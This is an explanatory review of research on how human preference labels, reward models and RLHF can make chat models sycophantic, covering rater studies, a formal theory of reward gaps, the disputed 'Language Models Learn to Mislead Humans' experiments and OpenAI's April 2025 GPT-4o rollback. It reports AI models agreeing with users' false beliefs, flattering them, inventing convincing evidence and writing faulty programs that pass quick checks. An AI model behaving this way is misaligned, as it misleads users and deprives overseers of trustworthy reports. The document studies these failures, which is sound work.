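The way developers ask for a judgment can change it. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators score individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between answers in pairs. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated model. For 58% of 500 pairs, the scores implied a different result from the direct choice.

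Much of the 58% disagreement is probably noise rather than evidence that raters have no real preferences. Ties count as disagreement, so if two answers both scored 6 and an annotator then chose one of them, the two judgments didn't match. Ordinary differences between people add to the total. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), an earlier study of written arguments, pooled the judgments of many annotators for each item. The argument with the higher score won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% when the scores were clearly apart.

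In a qualitative analysis, Bansal and colleagues found that annotators favoured accuracy when they compared two answers and denser answers when they scored them one at a time. Seeing a second answer might alert people to an error, since two answers that contradict each other can't both be right. If so, pairwise labels would reward accuracy more than single ratings do, but the analysis doesn't measure by how much.

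*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) provides randomised evidence that instructions affect raters' choices, although its participants compared routes in a simple computer game, not pieces of text. All participants learned the same scoring rules for a delivery vehicle. Some then learned to judge a route by the points it had earned, and others by how close its moves came to the best ones available. A vehicle can earn points on its way into a dead end, so the two standards sometimes favour different routes.

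After this training, participants' choices followed the standard they had learned significantly more closely than an untrained group's did. Changing only the wording of the question also had significant effects, but not for every standard and setting. When participants trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a new game, only the simpler standard carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the harder standard had tired people out, which is a reason to keep instructions for raters short.

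A developer could probably get different labels by telling raters to put accuracy first. No experiment found so far has randomly assigned some raters of chatbot answers to receive that instruction and measured how much more often they chose the accurate answer.

### How often people find the error

Raters have room to improve at finding factual errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each question, then added errors to one of them. Three non-experts judged every pair. When they picked a winner, they chose the answer without the added errors 77% of the time. They called 18% of the pairs ties.

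The researchers tried two remedies, but only on AI judges. With a short prompt, GPT-4o chose the accurate answer 63% of the time. Adding a tool that checked claims with a web search raised this to 81%. A more detailed prompt, which among other things told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, raised it to 78% without a search. People might also do better if they worked out their own answer before reading the others, but the experiment didn't test this.

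*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people check facts. The team, at Google DeepMind, paid participants to research 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers and decide whether each was accurate. The hard sentences in the table are the 280 about which an AI fact-checker was least confident.

| Who judged | Sentences | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, first round | All | 75.1% |
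| Majority of raters, first round | All | 80.6% |
| One rater, later round | All | 82.7% |
| One rater, no AI help | Hard | 69.3% |
| One rater, shown search results and quotations | Hard | 73.3% |

In the first round, individual raters were wrong about a quarter of the time, even though they had internet access and were explicitly told to check. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made independent errors, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, from five or six raters per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

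The later round drew on the same pool of raters, and Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. But raters also spent longer on each sentence, about 4.6 minutes compared with 2.4 in the first round, which may explain some of the gain. Finding out how much would require an experiment that randomly assigns different time limits.

None of these judgments is a preference label, but a rough calculation shows how more accurate checking might affect one. Suppose a rater checks both answers in a pair, one true and one false. If only one seems accurate, the rater picks it. If both seem equally accurate, the rater chooses by style and picks the false answer 60% of the time. A rater who judges 75.1% of claims correctly would then choose the true answer 71% of the time, and one who judges 82.7% correctly would choose it 80% of the time. The calculation assumes that the rater always acts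 on what the check shows.

AI help improved raters' accuracy only when it didn't include a verdict. Showing raters search results and quotations raised their accuracy on the hard sentences by 4 points. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. In the later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

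Developers differ on whether to allow such help. NVIDIA banned AI tools for HelpSteer3-Preference, while the annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, could use search engines and leading chatbots under strict guidelines.

Another option is to ask raters about accuracy separately. For part of *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, experts marked each response as correct or incorrect. This at least shows what the rater believed about the facts, though a halo effect can still distort the answer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable, trained annotators could partly prevent this distortion.

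The benefit of expertise is the least certain. The *Multimodal RewardBench* experts earned $250 an hour and presumably catch errors that a crowdworker would miss. But no study found so far compares how often experts and non-experts choose the accurate response on the same factual pairs.

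## From biased labels to model behaviour

A user writes that goldfish forget everything after three seconds and asks whether a small bowl is therefore enough. Before RLHF, a chat model repeats the myth in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time, slightly more often than in most of the released datasets. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 62% win rate means agreement gets 0.5 more reward than correction.

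Under the ideal form of RLHF described earlier, with a training strength (β) of 2, each agreeing answer gains a factor of e^(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 relative to each correcting one. The share of agreeing answers becomes

(0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 54%

The model now repeats the myth more often than not. The same process makes it more likely to state the truth if raters tend to prefer accurate answers.

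| Strength of training (β) | Share agreeing if agreement earns 0.5 more | Share agreeing if correction earns 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 5 | 84% | 3% |

### What decides the direction

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

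covariance of A and e^(βr) / average of e^(βr)

where r is the reward and both quantities are taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(βr). Since A is either 1 or 0, the change also equals

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / average of e^(βr)

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the goldfish case this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52 ≈ 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%.

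Because of the factor p × (1 − p), the same labels change a model less if it rarely agreed with the myth before training. If the goldfish model had repeated the myth only 1% of the time, training at β = 2 would have raised that to 2.7%.

When training is weak, the direction depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this reward gap to the raters. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairings. When the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the reward gap is positive if and only if this average is positive.

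A majority of votes for agreement is not enough. Let nine in ten of the agreeing answers about goldfish beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth adds something absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

Very weak training would make this model agree slightly less often. Stronger training would make it agree more often, because the other agreeing answers still have an advantage once the absurd ones have become rare. At β = 1, the share of agreeing answers would rise from 30% to about 37%. The same labels can therefore make a model agree more or less often, depending on how strongly a developer trains it.

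Real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which this mismatch reverses the sign of the gap. They also show that the gap is still positive if the bias towards agreement is large enough compared with the formula's error.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour sycophantic answers. A rater may like the more supportive answer, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter much, models trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters. They did not test this.

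### From labels to a reward model

The theory assumes that the reward model has unlimited labels and learns the raters' preferences perfectly. An actual reward model might exaggerate a preference or miss it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for exaggeration with their controlled pairs, in which one version of an answer has more of a single feature. The features were length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and the tests covered four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of pairs.

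Those averages don't apply to every feature. Reward models and people disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for vagueness and jargon, which the models favoured far more than people did. For sycophancy, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The two still disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs, not much better than the 50% expected if their choices were unrelated.

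The people who judged these pairs had not labelled the reward models' training data, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two groups of raters rather than from a problem in training.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used a different method and also found more exaggeration of style than of sycophancy. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and of Community Alignment, so for each pair they could compare the models trained on the rater's choice with those that weren't.

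On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too much on length and on whether a response complied with the request. They did badly when the rater had chosen a shorter answer or a refusal. Features related to sycophancy made little difference overall. The models also did worse on unseen pairs in which only the chosen response adopted the user's framing without question. If they had learned an exaggerated preference for the user's framing, those pairs should have been easy to predict.

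Wu studied the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved with 16% of the labels reversed in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% reversed in one with 2 billion.

The usual check on a reward model would hardly reveal this. It measures how often the chosen response gets the higher score, so a gap of 0.1 counts the same as a gap of 2. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

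Along with the smaller gap, Wu found that scores came to depend more on length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, when the labels contained no information about what raters preferred. A developer can compensate for a smaller gap by training harder if every preference shrinks equally, but training harder on this model would make answers longer without making them better.

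The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so real errors may do more damage than the same number of random ones. Wu didn't test errors that favour agreement, though, which are the kind the claim about preference labels describes.

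### From a reward model to a chat model

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. In each prompt, a user either suggested an answer to a factual question or challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers had a chat model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts.

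On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling with a different chat model, generating N answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

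The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. The instructions that produced the agreeing answers could also have made them more encouraging or less hedged, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Even taken at face value, the figure means these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The overall effect of training depends on which prompts a developer uses and how large the gaps are on each.

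That may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- *Feedback sycophancy* is giving a text more praise because the user likes it.
- *Answer sycophancy* is changing the answer to a factual question to fit the user's guess.
- *Mimicry* is repeating a user's mistake, in this case discussing a poem under the wrong poet's name.

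Using a reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model. Because mimicry changed in opposite directions, the labels alone can't explain the results. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts, and either difference could have contributed.

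Their experiment on misconceptions also shows that a reward model can score a false answer above an available truthful one. They told the model to agree with the user and sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception, but some answers still refuted it. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer with the highest reward was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that always preferred a truthful answer would have chosen a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time. The reward model therefore favored a false answer over an available truthful one for about half of these misconceptions.

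### From a chat model back to people

If training exploits the errors that raters miss, people should approve of the trained model's answers more often even when they are no more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small, now outdated models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program.

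| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The judges earned more when they were right, so when they approved wrong answers, they seem to have missed the errors rather than knowingly accepted them. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, while the trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

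The programming result doesn't show the effect of preference labels, because Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed two easy tests, to imitate a person who checks quickly.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiments' code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the programming task, for example, the training code cut off about 35% of the prompts, which left the model without part of the problem or its tests. A model that can't see the whole problem has little chance of becoming more correct, so looking correct may be its only way to earn more reward.

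Chandna and colleagues corrected the setting based on Arena votes and reran it. They found no evidence for the original claim, and the trained model's answers seemed to become much more accurate. They did not rerun the other two settings. The original experiments are therefore weak evidence that RLHF on human labels teaches models to mislead. They are better evidence that people with little time approve many wrong answers, since the judges accepted 30% to 47% of them even before RLHF.

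### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025. Users found it too flattering, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced answers that were overly supportive but disingenuous. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

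An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal gives a correction 0.3 more reward than an agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal gives the agreeing answer 0.8 more. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the correction comes out ahead by 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. If the split is 70% to 30%, the agreeing answer comes out ahead by 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03, and training starts to favour it.

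The company's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. It let a small group of users try the update and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release check for sycophancy, and it released the update because these users seemed to like it.

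This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more sycophantic by rewarding what users approve of, but weaker evidence about preference labels. A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, and only some users give one. OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the change, but it has not published an experiment that removes the thumbs signal and keeps the rest of the update. Neither account specifies what the main signal consisted of. If it included human comparisons, preference labels had been helping to limit the flattery.

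### Sycophancy from other sources

The main objection to blaming the labels is that models can be sycophantic without them. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. They concluded that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning on example answers probably contribute to sycophancy. Sycophancy also tends to increase with model size, which biased labels don't explain by themselves. Larger models may be better at working out what the user believes.

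The two explanations are compatible. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the labels help set the direction of the change, and the starting model affects its size through p × (1 − p), which is largest when the model already agrees half the time. Sycophancy from pretraining could therefore increase the effect of biased labels. But because sycophancy can come from pretraining, finding it after RLHF is weak evidence about the labels unless someone also measured the model before RLHF.

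Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge. They first searched a list of 3,602 values for 20, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Another model, whose instructions didn't mention sycophancy, then wrote scoring rules for each value. The rules for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

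For each value, the researchers trained one copy of the model with rules that emphasised it and one with rules that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test conversations and the second in 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference had grown from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values.

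The effect is modest. A model trained with neutral rules scored 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about 2 points and emphasising their opposites subtracted about 1. The researchers had picked the values because they expected an effect, and when they tried 20 random values instead, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that sycophancy can grow without human labels, but not that AI judges usually cause it.

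AI judges have other weaknesses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, three leading models from 2024 and 2025 chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. When Wu put pressure on AI judges after they had chosen a response, the median judge changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A company that replaced people with judges like these could get labels that reward flattery more.

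Some sycophancy is unrelated to rewards during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 finished models a short profile of the user immediately before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average, more than twice the difference in the judge experiment. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some developers have evidently found ways to keep any biases in the labels from producing much sycophancy on this test.

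### What developers train on now

Companies keep their mix of human and AI labels private, as Lambert notes, so outsiders can't tell how much a leading model's training in 2026 depends on human comparisons. OpenAI said in 2025 that its reinforcement learning combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and popular with users, but it didn't give the weights. Developers can reward correct results directly in mathematics and code, so raters' tastes need not matter there. They could matter more in advice and conversation, where many answers can't be checked automatically.

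Developers can also try to correct the labels or the reward model, but few published corrections have been shown to improve factual accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues tested a simple change: before the Claude 2 reward model scored a conversation, they inserted a user request for truthful answers and a reply in which the assistant agreed. Best-of-N sampling then chose less sycophantic answers than with the unmodified reward model. In the test on misconceptions, it also chose more truthful answers, but still did much worse than the ideal selector. The change needed no new labels, so the reward model must already have contained some information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

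Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples. They took pairs in which neither response had a given fault, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the preferred response higher. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Its scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

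For sycophancy, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen flattery less often than people did, and the new examples widened that gap. This is a failure only if the aim is to match people's choices. Someone who wants accurate answers might prefer a reward model that chooses flattery less often, but the researchers didn't measure whether this made answers more accurate.

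Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty is

(1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the goldfish case this is ½ × ln(2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreement and returns the model to 30%. The penalty prevents training from making the model worse, but doesn't correct the answers that were wrong before. It also requires a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the false belief. Shapira and colleagues didn't try it on a model, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

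Movva and colleagues improved safety by reversing the Arena votes against refusals, but they didn't test factual accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. They haven't trained a model on data balanced this way.

When Wen and colleagues replaced the human-like reward with one for correct answers, the model answered correctly more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often, although the bugs in their code make the size of the benefit uncertain. This approach requires having the right answers in advance. For the questions about long passages, three to five people had worked without a time limit to establish each answer.
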